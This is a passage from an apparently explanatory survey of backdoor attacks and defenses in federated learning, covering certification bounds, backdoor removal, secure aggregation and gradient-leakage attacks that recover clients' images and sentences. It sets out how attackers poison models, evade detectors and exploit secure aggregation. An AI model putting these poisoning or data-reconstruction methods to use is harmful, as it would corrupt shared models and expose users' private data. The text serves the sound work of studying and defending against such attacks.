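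Unlike hashing, however, clustering makes a client's group depend on what the client sends. In CARVY-FL, an attacker can change its own cluster by sending a false first update. This might even move honest clients between groups, because the server clusters all the updates together and sets the number of groups by the size of the largest cluster. The rule of one spoiled vote per attacker assumes that the honest clients' groups stay the same, so these certificates hold only if the attackers behave honestly until the server has fixed the groups.

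The test data also suit the method unusually well, because the clients fall into five equally large types that share no classes. Even so, the clustering merged some types in one of ten runs on Fashion-MNIST with 50 images per client, and in one of ten with 500. Certified accuracy was lower in those runs, though still above FLCert's.

Under an actual backdoor attack with eight malicious clients, CARVY-FL reduced the attack success rate by about 50% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST compared with FLCert. With ten or eleven malicious clients, it sometimes did worse than FLCert. The test placed each of CARVY-FL's attackers in a separate group, so ten attackers controlled half the votes, while hashing spread FLCert's ten attackers across an average of 8.7 groups.

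### Voting among noisy copies of one model

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoids training hundreds of models. In each round, the server averages the updates as usual, then clips the global model, rather than the updates, to a maximum length ρ. It then adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter before the next round. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 copies of the finished model, adds different noise to each and takes a majority vote of their predictions.

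The proof compares the backdoored model with the clean model that the same training would have produced without the attack. If the attack moved the parameters only slightly, the noisy copies of the two models are hard to tell apart, and a label that wins clearly among one set also wins among the other. Each later honest round clips and adds noise again, which makes the difference still harder to see. When all attackers are alike and the server keeps ρ and σ constant, the prediction cannot change if the size of the trigger, ‖δ‖, satisfies

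‖δ‖ < (σ / (A L)) × √( −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²) / (2cˢ) ), with c = 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1

Here p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two labels, L measures how strongly a change to a training example affects the gradient, s is the number of rounds after the attack, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attack strength, A, is the product of the number of attackers, each attacker's weight in the average, the scaling factor, the number of local training steps, the learning rate and the share of poisoned examples. Doubling the number of attackers therefore halves the trigger size the method can certify.

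Later rounds help less the closer c is to 1. If ρ is twice σ, c is 0.954, and 100 honest rounds make the certified trigger size about ten times larger. With the default settings that Cao and colleagues list in *FLCert*, ρ = 15 and σ = 0.01, c is so close to 1 that later rounds add practically nothing. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues found that longer training did not increase the largest trigger size they could certify.

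The bound holds only if all the attackers attack in the same single round and train honestly in every other round. Calculating it also requires their scaling factor and share of poisoned examples, which the attackers choose and the server cannot see. The loss must be a convex function of the parameters, which excludes ordinary deep networks, so the tests used logistic regression on handwritten characters and loan records. The value of L in those tests also rests on the assumption that the attacker changes an example's features but not its label, although backdoor attackers usually change both.

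Cao and colleagues object that a malicious client can alter its data without limit, so they give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero for even one malicious client. The objection is sound for an operator who wants protection against unknown attacks, because an operator can try to keep fake clients out but cannot control the size of an attacker's trigger.

CRFL's bound is more useful for comparing training settings. When Xie and colleagues replaced plain averaging with RFA, the rule based on the geometric median, the certified trigger size grew considerably because RFA gave the attackers' updates very little weight.

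*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) also calculates how large an attack the prediction for each test input withstands, then uses the highest of these values to represent the whole model. Other inputs may have much less protection, so this figure is a poor measure of the model's typical security.

### Certificates from differential privacy

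Client-level differential privacy also yields certificates for single predictions, as Xie and colleagues showed. Let F_A be the model's average confidence in its top label over many runs of private training, and F_B its average confidence in the runner-up. If δ is negligible, k malicious clients can divide F_A by at most e^(kε) and multiply F_B by at most the same factor. The top label stays ahead if

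k < ln(F_A / F_B) / (2ε)

If the model is 90% confident in the top label and 10% in the runner-up, and ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.2, so the prediction withstands two malicious clients. At ε = 3, which reduced backdoor accuracy to 6% in the tests by Naseri and colleagues, certifying a prediction against even one malicious client requires the model to be over 400 times as confident in the top label as in the runner-up. A defense can therefore work well against known attacks but have no useful certificate.

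In a test with 200 clients and two digits, 0 and 1, the best ε was about 0.63. The model was 97% accurate without attackers, and its most secure predictions withstood about four malicious clients. At this ε, the test's δ of 0.0029 would have limited the number of malicious clients withstood to four even for predictions made with 100% confidence.

These certificates need many complete training runs because the formula uses the model's average confidence over the randomness of training. Xie and colleagues used 1,000 runs. Each run reuses the clients' data and weakens their privacy. By the simplest accounting rule, 1,000 runs at ε = 0.63 give a total ε of 630, which provides no meaningful privacy. Fewer runs preserve more privacy but reduce confidence in the certificates. For telling planes from birds in CIFAR-10, a total ε of about 10 was enough to certify predictions against up to four malicious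 clients, but only at a confidence level of 80%.

### What the guarantees cost

Splitting clients into disjoint groups need not increase each client's work, because each client trains with only one group. In *FLCert*, a group's model converged in fewer than 100 rounds, while a single global model needed about 1,000 rounds, each involving a tenth of the clients. With the same amount of work per client, certified accuracy with 100 malicious clients was 73%, one percentage point below the best result with longer training.

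The extra computation comes when people use the model, because every prediction requires running all the models. Storing 500 models of 10 MB each would also take up 5 GB on a phone. Cao and colleagues suggest compressing the models and running them in parallel. An operator could also run them on a server, but a keyboard app would then have to send the server what its users type.

A certificate doesn't necessarily mean better protection against existing attacks. When there were few or no malicious clients, a single global model generally had similar or higher accuracy than FLCert's ensemble and a lower attack success rate. When there were more malicious clients, the ensemble did better than the single model, except when the server used FLTrust, which resisted the attacks with or without voting.

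Certified accuracy on ordinary test images is also a poor guide to rare inputs. FLCert's results were similar for images with and without a pixel trigger, because clean models mostly ignore a small patch. But models trained on small groups of clients are more likely to disagree about a Southwest plane or a digit in unusual handwriting. When the winning label leads by only a few votes, the certificate covers few attackers or none, so it probably gives the least protection on the inputs where a backdoor is easiest to plant.

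Disjoint groups require an impractical number of models for very large populations, because they can never guarantee robustness against more attackers than half the number of groups. If 0.01% of a billion phones were malicious, the server would have to train at least 200,000 models. Random subsets scale better because their guarantee depends on the share of malicious clients. With 1,000 phones per model, about 90% of the models would be free of attackers, and the winning label would need a lead of about 19 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error.

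Ten hospitals could form five pairs and train one model per pair. A four-to-one vote among the models would then withstand one malicious hospital, and a unanimous vote would withstand two. But each model would learn from only two hospitals, which defeats much of the purpose of training together.

All of these guarantees also depend on the number of malicious clients, which the server cannot check. As Cao and colleagues point out, an attacker with one powerful computer can simulate many phones. If an input's certificate allows for up to 100 malicious clients and an attacker registers 300, the guarantee for that input no longer applies, although the attack may still fail.

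## Removing a backdoor from the global model and training it to resist

An operator may find out only after training that the global model contains a backdoor. Most repair methods for centrally trained models need clean examples, either to find the neurons a backdoor uses or to retrain the model without it. A federated server often has no such data, so it has to rely on the clients, updates it stored during training, or data from elsewhere.

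A small clean dataset may not be enough to remove a backdoor. Lian and colleagues gave their server 100 clean images to repair backdoored CIFAR-10 models. Retraining briefly on these images left the backdoors in place, and so did fine-pruning, which first removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. Neural Cleanse reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 12% in the best case, but also lowered main-task accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points.

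### Letting clients vote on what to prune

In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) adapted pruning to use the clients' data. Each client runs the trained global model on its own examples and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. Backdoors often rely on neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate, so the server removes the least active neurons first. It stops when accuracy on a small validation set drops by more than one percentage point between two tests. A server without validation data can ask the clients to report their accuracy at each stage.

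Clients send either a ranking of the neurons or a vote to keep or prune each one. They don't send the recorded values, because these could reveal something about their data and an attacker could send extreme ones. With ten clients and 50 neurons, one malicious client can shift a neuron's average rank by at most 4.9 places, or change one vote out of ten. Both are a tenth of the possible range, so by this measure voting limits a malicious client no more than ranking does.

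Pruning alone was unreliable. Wu and colleagues tested 18 backdoors on the MNIST digits, each of which made the model mistake one digit for another. Pruning by ranking reduced ASR below 10% for five of them, and pruning by voting did so for seven. Voting nearly eliminated the backdoor that turned a marked 9 into a 1. But with the backdoor that turned a marked 9 into a 5, the model still classified marked 9s as 5s in 99.9% of cases, even after the server had removed 39 of the 50 neurons. Some backdoors evidently rely on neurons that the model also uses to recognize ordinary digits.

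The server therefore also trims extreme weights. It sets every weight in the layer to zero that lies outside

μ ± cσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights and c is a threshold such as 3. The idea is that most features of an image support the correct label, so a backdoor needs unusually large weights to outweigh them. In a small network with 16 neurons in this layer, trimming alone reduced the average ASR from over 99% to 3.2%. It had no effect in a network with 50 neurons, probably because the backdoor could spread over many spare neurons with ordinary weights. Pruning first removes that spare capacity.

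Both steps lower main-task accuracy, so the clients can train the pruned model for about ten more rounds before the server trims it. The table gives ASR, then main-task accuracy, averaged over all the backdoors in each test.

| Dataset | Before repair | Pruned and trimmed | With extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% / 98.3% | 8.4% / 94.4% | 4.7% / 96.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.7% / 88.1% | 1.9% / 82.5% | 6.4% / 86.4% |
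| CIFAR-10, split trigger | 87.6% / 72.4% | 13.0% / 71.0% | 32.7% / 71.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the extra training raised accuracy by half a percentage point, but it also more than doubled the attack success rate (ASR) because the attackers took part in it. Four of the ten clients were malicious. One of their backdoors, which made the model label trucks as deer, had an ASR of 4.1% without the extra training and 49.1% with it.

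Attackers can also lie in the vote, or train the backdoor into neurons that ordinary inputs use. Wu and colleagues report that neither tactic made much difference, but only about 10% of their clients were malicious. If four of ten clients were malicious, every neuron the backdoor needs would get at least four votes to keep it. The server would then prune neurons that up to three honest clients need before it pruned the backdoor's neurons. If the server relies on clients to report accuracy, malicious clients could also falsely report an early drop in accuracy to stop the pruning.

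*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning* (Mastour, Haidar and colleagues, 2026) uses idle neurons to detect poisoned inputs, leaving the backdoor in the model. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up updates without decrypting them, so the server cannot inspect what individual clients send. The defense therefore monitors the model during use and rejects an input if neurons that are normally quiet for the predicted class become unusually active. It needs a small clean dataset to learn what normal activity looks like. It detected every poisoned image for a model with an ASR of 99%. Rejecting all images would achieve the same result, so the defense's usefulness also depends on how many clean images it accepts.

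### Making clean data on the server

In *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the server generates images from descriptions such as "a small airplane beneath a cloudy sky". In each round, it filters the updates by clustering, much as FLAME does, and averages the rest. It then trains the new global model to match the outputs of CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, on the generated images. Because CLIP was not trained on the attacker's data, this should weaken the link between the trigger and the target label.

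Against a fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, the method reduced ASR from 96.1% to 2.8%. FLAME reached 3.6% in the same test, so the clustering may account for most of the reduction. The two differed more in main-task accuracy, which was 81.5% with CLIP and 70.8% with FLAME. CLIP is a good teacher for CIFAR-10 because it already recognizes classes such as planes and frogs. It would probably be a much worse teacher for medical scans, and it cannot help with predicting typed text.

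### Subtracting a known attacker's updates

If a detector has identified the malicious client, the server can try to remove just that client's contribution. Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, start by subtracting everything the client added to the global model:

w′ = w − (1/N) Σₜ Δₜ

Here w is the final global model, N is the number of clients, and Δₜ is the attacker's update in round t. The formula assumes plain averaging with equal weights and that all clients take part in every round.

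Subtracting the attacker's updates leaves honest clients' reactions to them in the model. Suppose one of ten clients sends +1.0 for a parameter in each of five rounds. After averaging, this adds a total of 0.5 to the parameter's global value of 1.0. Honest clients meanwhile push the parameter down by 0.2, so it ends at 1.3. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.8, but without the attack the value would have been 1.0. Over many rounds, such errors can ruin the model.

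The server uses knowledge distillation to restore accuracy. It runs the old, backdoored model on unlabeled images and trains the damaged model to give the same probabilities. These contain more information than a label, such as that a certain 7 looks somewhat like a 1. The server also softens the probabilities by dividing the model's raw scores by a "temperature" before converting them. With scores of 4 for "7" and 2 for "1", the probabilities are 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, and 62% and 38% at a temperature of 4. If none of the images contains the trigger, the old model behaves normally on them and shouldn't pass on the backdoor.

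*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, a follow-up by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, compared this method with retraining from scratch without the attacker. The table again lists ASR first, then main-task accuracy.

| Task | Backdoored | After subtraction | After distillation | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% / 84.1% | 0.0% / 32.9% | 2.2% / 84.8% | 3.8% / 84.3% |
| Traffic signs | 96.0% / 99.7% | 0.0% / 11.2% | 0.0% / 99.2% | 0.0% / 99.6% |
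| Film reviews | 100% / 92.4% | 5.6% / 91.6% | 7.5% / 92.9% | 8.9% / 92.4% |

These are very good results under easy conditions. One of the ten clients was an attacker, all clients had IID data, and the server's unlabeled examples came from the same distribution as the clients' data. A server with that much representative data could use other defenses too.

Subtracting the attacker's updates does not guarantee a clean model, because honest clients computed their later updates from a backdoored one. The Chameleon experiments showed that honest images with the target label can reinforce a backdoor, and subtraction leaves that reinforcement in place. Wu and colleagues argue that subtraction does guarantee a clean model because only the attacker's updates contain the backdoor, but they do not account for this effect. Semantic triggers are a further risk, since a public dataset used for distillation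 may contain a few cars with racing stripes. According to the follow-up, the method still works if less than 10% of the distillation data contains the trigger.

The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) points out that the server must be able to tell which client sent which updates. Some other methods avoid storing updates by relying on the departing client. *Federated Unlearning* (2022), for example, uses local unlearning to bring backdoor accuracy close to that of a retrained model. This suits a client that asks the operator to forget its data, but a malicious client has no reason to cooperate.

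### Rebuilding the model from stored updates

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, restart training without the detected attackers but have the server estimate most of the honest clients' updates. The server needs a record of every global model and every update from the original training. For each client and round, it calculates

Δ̂ = Δ_old + H (w_new − w_old)

where Δ_old is the update the client originally sent, w_old is the global model it started from, w_new is the rebuilt model at the same point, and H, as in FLDetector, estimates how updates change as the model moves. If a client sent +0.10 when a parameter was 1.3, the rebuilt model has 1.0 there, and H is −0.3, the estimate is 0.10 − 0.3 × (−0.3) = 0.19. FLDetector uses one H for all clients. When Cao and colleagues tried that for rebuilding, some models did little better than random guessing, so FedRecover estimates H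 separately for each client.

Errors in the estimates can build up, so clients still compute real updates in the first few rounds, the last few rounds and at regular intervals in between. The server also requests a real update when an estimate looks abnormally large. Suppose training takes 1,000 rounds, with real updates in the first 20, the last five and one in every 20 between them. Each client then computes 73 updates instead of 1,000, plus any that replace abnormal estimates.

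On MNIST, 40 malicious clients out of 100 reached an attack success rate of 100% against the trimmed mean. FedRecover reduced it to 1% with a test error of 7%, the same as full retraining, and saved the clients 88% of the work on average. It also worked when the detector had missed some attackers, who could still poison the rounds that used updates computed by the clients, but there were few such rounds.

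Cao and colleagues prove that the rebuilt model stays close to a retrained one if all attackers are known, the server uses plain averaging, and the loss is strongly convex, which excludes ordinary neural networks. In the long run, the distance between the two models is at most

ηM / (1 − √(1 − ημ))

where M is the largest error in one estimated update, η is the learning rate and μ measures how steeply the loss curves. If ημ is 0.01, the final distance could be about 200 times the largest error from a single round, which explains why the regular corrections matter.

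The saving of 88% is relative to a slow form of training, and the advantage largely disappeared when Khan and colleagues used a faster one. The methods also differ in what they demand from the server:

| Method | Work for clients | What the server needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Full training run | A list of attackers |
| Federated pruning | One or two votes, then about ten rounds if accuracy must recover | A small validation set, or clients' reports |
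| Subtraction and distillation | None | A list of attackers, one running total per client, unlabeled data |
| FedRecover | About 12% of retraining in the MNIST test | A list of attackers, every past model and update |

With 100 clients and a 10 MB model, the running totals take up 1 GB, while a full history of 1,000 rounds takes up about 1 TB. A group of hospitals could store either. FedRecover is harder to use with phones, because many take part only once and may have deleted their data by the time the server needs another update. Subtraction or ordinary retraining with new phones seems more practical there.

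### Leaving less room for a backdoor

The server can also try to make the model resistant during training. In *FLIP* (2022), honest clients search for patterns that would make the current global model choose a particular label. They add these patterns to their own images, keep the correct labels, and train on the result. Their updates counteract the backdoor directly instead of only diluting it. At prediction time, the model rejects inputs when its confidence is below a threshold.

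FLIP has a proof that ASR will fall and that accuracy on clean data can stay similar if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one. An operator can't check that condition without knowing the real trigger. The defense still worked in most cases against attackers who knew about it, though it slightly reduced accuracy. But searching for the trigger adds work for every honest client, and the method is poorly suited to semantic backdoors, which have no added pattern to reconstruct.

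Lockdown limits which parameters a backdoor can occupy by having each client train only a subset of the model, which the client chooses according to its own data. After training, the server removes parameters that too few clients included in their subsets, on the assumption that a backdoor relies on some parameters that honest clients don't need. Clients with rare data may also need parameters that few others choose, so this step could remove what the model learned from those clients. If an attacker uses only widely chosen parameters, the backdoor would survive the removal, but honest clients' training would interfere with it more.

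*TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the weakness that Neurotoxin exploits, which is that honest training hardly changes some parts of the model. Before each round, the server trains the global model on two sets of images unlike those the clients hold. It adds random noise to the first set and labels it at random, changing the noise and labels every round so that the model never finishes learning them. It labels the second set with the current model's predictions, which helps preserve ordinary accuracy. The server changes only about 15% of the parameters, choosing the groups that respond most to the random labels. Honest clients then adjust these parameters too, which interferes with the backdoor. The server also clips the updates it receives.

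In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the server selected ten of 100 clients per round, one of them always malicious, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. The attack lasted 600 rounds, or 100 for the optimized trigger. These are the backdoor accuracies at the end:

| Backdoor | Clipping only | FLAME | BackdoorIndicator | TrojanDam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern blended into the image | 79.5% | 88.8% | 46.6% | 10.0% |
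| Cars with striped walls | 64.4% | 67.4% | 51.8% | 14.9% |
| Rare images | 67.3% | 83.0% | 18.7% | 12.3% |
| Optimized trigger (PFedBA) | 97.5% | 99.0% | 96.6% | 36.0% |

Main-task accuracy was 0.5 to 3.1 points lower than with clipping alone. The results are impressive against an attacker who takes part in every round, which is when clipping does worst. When attackers avoided the parameters the server had protected, backdoor accuracy reached only 19.7%, because they had to use parameters that honest clients change often.

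The defense delays a persistent attacker but does not stop one. With 200 randomly labeled images, backdoor accuracy reached 35% in round 588. With 800 images, it took until round 2,104 to reach that level, but main-task accuracy fell from 89.0% to 86.7%. The choice of images matters more than the number. Against a blended pattern planted with Chameleon, backdoor accuracy was 23% when the server used photographs from CIFAR-100, 56% when it used pure noise and 65% when it used handwritten characters. CIFAR-100 closely resembles CIFAR-10 in style and size, and an operator with a more specialized task may not find such a close match. Dai and colleagues tested only image models.

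### Waiting for honest clients to overwrite it

The simplest repair would be to keep training and let the backdoor fade. How long that takes depends on the attack and on how the honest clients train. In the tests described earlier, some backdoors disappeared as soon as the attack stopped, while others lasted more than 1,000 rounds.

Backdoors planted by several clients can also last. Lian and colleagues cite FCBA, in which 14 malicious clients train on different combinations of trigger pieces. After 120 rounds without attackers, its attack success rate was still 99.5% on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs. An operator who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure this decline, so they can't tell how long to wait for the backdoor to fade.

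A long run of clean rounds may also never happen. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and the server selects 1,000 per round, the chance of 100 consecutive rounds without an attacker is about one in 22,000. With 50 phones per round, it is 61%. Selecting fewer phones makes it more realistic to wait for a clean run, but it also gives each malicious update more weight in its round.

The same problem limits any repair that is followed by more training. Even a perfect repair only returns the model to the clean state from which BackFed's attackers started. Wu and colleagues' pruned models regained part of their backdoors after only about ten rounds. The repair has to be the last change to the model before release unless the operator can identify the attackers and keep them from enrolling again.

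## What secure aggregation hides from the server

The server has to know which client sent which update to keep an attacker from enrolling again. Many systems deliberately hide this from the server with secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard protocol, which was designed with phones in mind.

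### Masks that cancel

The three clients in the first example had updates of +0.10, −0.10 and +0.05. The protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so the clients here multiply their updates by 100. The limit in this example is 1,000, so 1,003 becomes 3 and −1 becomes 999.

Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. For example, clients A and B might agree on 437, A and C on 812, and B and C on 256. The first client in each pair adds the mask to its update, and the second subtracts it.

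| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | + 437 + 812 | 259 |
| B | −10 | − 437 + 256 | 809 |
| C | 5 | − 812 − 256 | 937 |

The server adds the three numbers and gets 2,005, which wraps around to 5. This represents the true sum, +0.05, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Dividing by three gives the average update, about +0.017.

The server learns nothing about the updates except their total. Updates of +3.00, −3.10 and +0.15 would have the same total, and with different masks the server would have received the same three numbers. It therefore cannot tell whether A sent an ordinary update or an enormous one that another client happened to offset.

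A real update has a value for every parameter, and each value needs its own mask. Two clients therefore agree on a short secret seed and expand it into as many random numbers as they need. With about a million parameters and 1,000 clients, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without the protocol.

### When a client drops out

Suppose C agrees on its masks and then loses its connection. The server receives only 259 and 809, which add up to 68 after wrapping around. A's and B's updates add up to 0, but the server gets a different total because C's two masks are still in it.

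To prepare for this, each client splits the secret key used to generate its masks into shares and gives one to every other client. A set number of shares, the threshold, can rebuild the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. With a threshold of two, A and B can help the server rebuild C's key. The server then calculates 812 and 256, subtracts them and gets 0.

But if C is only slow, and its 937 arrives after the server has rebuilt the key, the server can undo both masks and read C's update. Each client therefore also adds a private mask and gives the others shares of that too. Honest participants reveal their shares of a client's key if it dropped out, or their shares of its private mask if its update arrived. They never reveal both, so a late update stays hidden.

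A dishonest server could collect both kinds of share by telling some clients that C had dropped out and others that it hadn't. A threshold above half of the clients prevents this if no clients help the server. If up to a third of them might help it, the threshold has to be above two thirds. Clients also need registered identities, because otherwise the server could surround one real client with simulated ones.

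The server has to do much more computing when clients drop out. In a test with 500 clients and 100,000 parameters, it needed 2 seconds of computing time when every client stayed and 62 seconds when 10% dropped out. In a later version, SecAgg+, each client shares masks with only a few others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), the server's communication then grows roughly in proportion to the number of clients rather than to its square.

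### Which defenses still work

Any defense that compares, clusters or ranks single updates is impossible if the server sees only their sum.

| Defense | What the server needs | Works with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, median, trimmed mean, Bulyan | Every update | No |
| FLTrust, FLAME, FoolsGold, DeepSight | Every update | No |
| FLDetector, FedRecover | Each client's past updates | No |
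| CrowdGuard, FLShield | Single updates to test or blend | No |
| Norm clipping | The length of every update | Only if clients clip |
| FLCert | One model per group | Yes, within each group |
| BaFFLe | The global model | Yes |
| Pruning, noise added to the global model | The global model | Yes |

Losing the ability to clip updates is probably the most serious loss for the server, because clipping completely stopped BackFed's one-round attack. With secure aggregation, honest clients can still clip their own updates, but the attacker won't. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not check what clients send. They expect the operator to notice an absurd total and repeat the round with other clients, but not to notice a client that doubles its values. If A sends 20 instead of 10, the total is 15 instead of 5, which would not look unusual.

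The robust learning rate is a partial exception, because it needs only the number of clients whose updates would raise or lower each parameter. Clients could vote up or down on each parameter through a second secure sum, but a malicious client could then enter 50 votes instead of one, or submit a vote that contradicts its update.

Checks on the global model can reveal that something is wrong but not which client caused it. If the server searched for the culprit by leaving out one client at a time, it could work out individual clients' updates, which secure aggregation is meant to hide. For example, if the updates from clients A, B and C add up to 5, and those from A and B add up to 0, then C's update must be 5.

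### What an update reveals

An update can reveal the data used to compute it. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 0.2 and 0.7, and its output has an error of 0.5. The gradient for each weight is the input times the error, or 0.10 and 0.35, and the gradient for the neuron's constant term is the error, 0.5. Anyone who sees these gradients can divide the first two by the third to recover the inputs exactly.

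If we add a second example with inputs 0.9 and 0.1 and an error of −0.3, the summed gradients are −0.17, 0.32 and 0.2. The same division now gives −0.85 and 1.6, which match neither example's inputs.

For larger networks and batches, attackers usually start with random data x′ and adjust them until they produce nearly the same gradient g as the client sent:

minimize ‖∇L(x′) − g‖²

where L is the model's training loss. Researchers disagree about how well this works in practice. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, call these attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They used the same perceptual scale as the FLShield tests and treated any reconstruction that scored above 0.1 as unrecognizable. One attack on four CIFAR-10 images scored 0.02 when the client took a single training step, 0.15 after four steps and 0.25 after eight. Attacks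 worked only early in training, and reconstructions often lost the private details, such as the time on a clock.

Du and colleagues also found that rounding each value in the update to two bits stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy by at most 5% in a test on CIFAR-100. Their general claim that simple measures preserve accuracy is weaker because they count a loss of up to 30% as acceptable. They experimented only with images.

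Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion at the same conference in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*. They argue that earlier attacks failed because their search methods were poor, not because the updates contained too little information. A batch of 64 CIFAR-10 images has about 197,000 pixel values, while a common network such as ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the attacker has far more equations than unknowns. Their attack, which matches only selected parts of the gradient, reconstructed images accurately under settings taken from published studies and industrial software. If they are right, the failures that Du and colleagues recorded show the limits of particular attacks and are poor grounds for leaving updates unprotected.

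Text is no safer. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) reconstructed text from updates to Gemma 3 4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. Their word-overlap score stayed above 70% even when the update contained some noise of the kind used in differential privacy.

These attacks all use one client's update, so secure aggregation makes them much harder. Fan and colleagues point out that a malicious server could still send out tampered models that keep other clients' contributions out of the sum. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that clients can detect tampering by checking the model's parameters before they train, and that this keeps such attacks from being a serious threat in practice.

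### Sentences recovered from the sum

The sum can also leak training data. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recovered other clients' sentences without access to their individual updates. The attacker is an ordinary client that follows the protocol. It compares the global model before and after a round to get the average update, then subtracts its own contribution. In the three-client example, A subtracts its own update of 10 from the total of 5, which leaves −5 as the sum of B's and C's updates.

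In many language models, the update changes only the input parameters for words the clients used, so the attacker can tell which words those were. The attacker assembles candidate sentences from these words and checks whether each sentence's gradient is present in the sum. It then subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find.

In one test, four clients each trained on 32 short film-review excerpts. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 exactly and produced no false ones. The first pass found 51, and the repeated subtraction found the other 49. When the excerpts came from company emails instead, the attack recovered 123 of 128. Three earlier attacks recovered no complete sentences in any of the tests. Unlike the image attacks that Du and colleagues tested, this one worked equally well when clients took several training steps.

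With 512 excerpts in the sum, the attack recovered just over 40% of them, and its success approached zero for much larger sums. It would usually fail on a round with 1,000 phones, but it could work on a few hospitals training on small batches. Longer texts also caused errors. With texts of up to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), a third of the sentences it reported were wrong. The full attack works on only one family of model designs. On GPT-2, which has a different design, a reduced version recovered just 38 of 2,208 sentences.

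In experiments by Shrikanth and colleagues, clipping did not reduce recovery, but every level of added noise they tried reduced it to zero. Future attacks may work better despite noise, as Kalikman and colleagues' attack did on single updates. For now, the result is a good reason to add noise as well as masks when few clients take part.

### Noise that also covers attackers

An operator might give up secure aggregation and have clients add noise to their updates instead. The server could then inspect each update while the noise protected the client's data, but the noise would also obscure the differences a detector relies on.

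Suppose two honest updates are typically 1 apart, and a malicious update is 3 away from them. If each client adds random noise of about 0.1 to each of a million parameters, any two updates are then about 141 apart. The malicious update is on average only 0.03 farther from an honest one than another honest update is, while the noise makes these distances vary by about 0.1. Averaging many updates cancels much of the noise, but the detector has to run before the server averages them.

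Li and colleagues reported in June 2026 that malicious clients can exploit secure aggregation to get backdoors past six leading defenses, and that every countermeasure the researchers tried considerably reduced accuracy or privacy.

### Privacy or inspection

The case for putting privacy first begins with Bonawitz and colleagues' observation that the server needs only the average of the clients' updates, while a single update can reveal words a user has typed. Nobody can take back a leaked message or medical record, but an operator can test a suspicious model and decide not to release it. Letting the server inspect individual updates would also require clients to trust it with much of the information that federated learning was meant to keep on their devices.

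Those who put integrity first reply that nobody can vouch for a model without checking the updates that went into it. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that encryption lets an attacker submit any parameters, and that a server without validation data will struggle to detect the attack by testing the model. Even a server with such data may have no examples of the rare inputs that trigger an edge-case backdoor. Privacy also keeps the server from identifying the attacker, so the same client can try again in later rounds.

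For phones, the argument for hiding updates from the server seems stronger. Detectors performed poorly in BackFed even with full access to every update, so giving them up sacrifices little protection. Losing clipping would matter more, but the server can confirm that an update is short enough without seeing its contents. Hospitals have a harder choice because a sum over ten members hides each of them less well, and a malicious member can attack in every round, which clipping does not stop. They may have to rely on contracts and audits of one another's training, or on proofs, multiple servers or trusted hardware that can check an update without revealing it.

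## Checking updates that stay encrypted

A server can check an update without seeing it if the client supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Clients usually prove that the update's length is within a clipping bound. Other methods split each update between servers, open it only inside protected hardware, or reveal the sum of the updates from each small group of clients.

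### How RoFL checks length

RoFL, the system by Lycklama and colleagues, adds commitments to the usual masking protocol. A commitment hides a number but fixes it, so the client can't change it later. To commit to a value w, the client picks a random number r and sends the pair

(gʷhʳ, gʳ)

where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out a large exponent from the result. A round then goes as follows:

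1. The server announces a length bound. It can base this on the median of the lengths that clients report openly, which reveals little about their data. Clients don't have to prove these reports, because a minority of false ones can't move the median far.
2. Each client trains, shrinks its update to the bound and rounds every change to a whole number of, for example, 8 bits.
3. It commits to every change separately, using its masks as the random numbers, and attaches a proof that the changes respect the bound.
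4. The server checks the proofs and multiplies the commitments, which adds up the exponents. With updates of 10, −10 and 5, the first halves multiply to g⁵hᴿ, where R is the sum of the random numbers.
5. The masking protocol gives the server R but not the separate random numbers. The server removes hᴿ and is left with g⁵. It can find the exponent because the sum is small.

The second halves multiply to gᴿ, so the server can also check that nobody used inconsistent masks.

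A proof about the sum of squares alone would not be safe, because the numbers wrap around at a limit. If the limit were 1,000, a client could send a change of 500. Its square, 250,000, would wrap around to 0, and the update would appear to have zero length. RoFL therefore also requires proof that each change is small.

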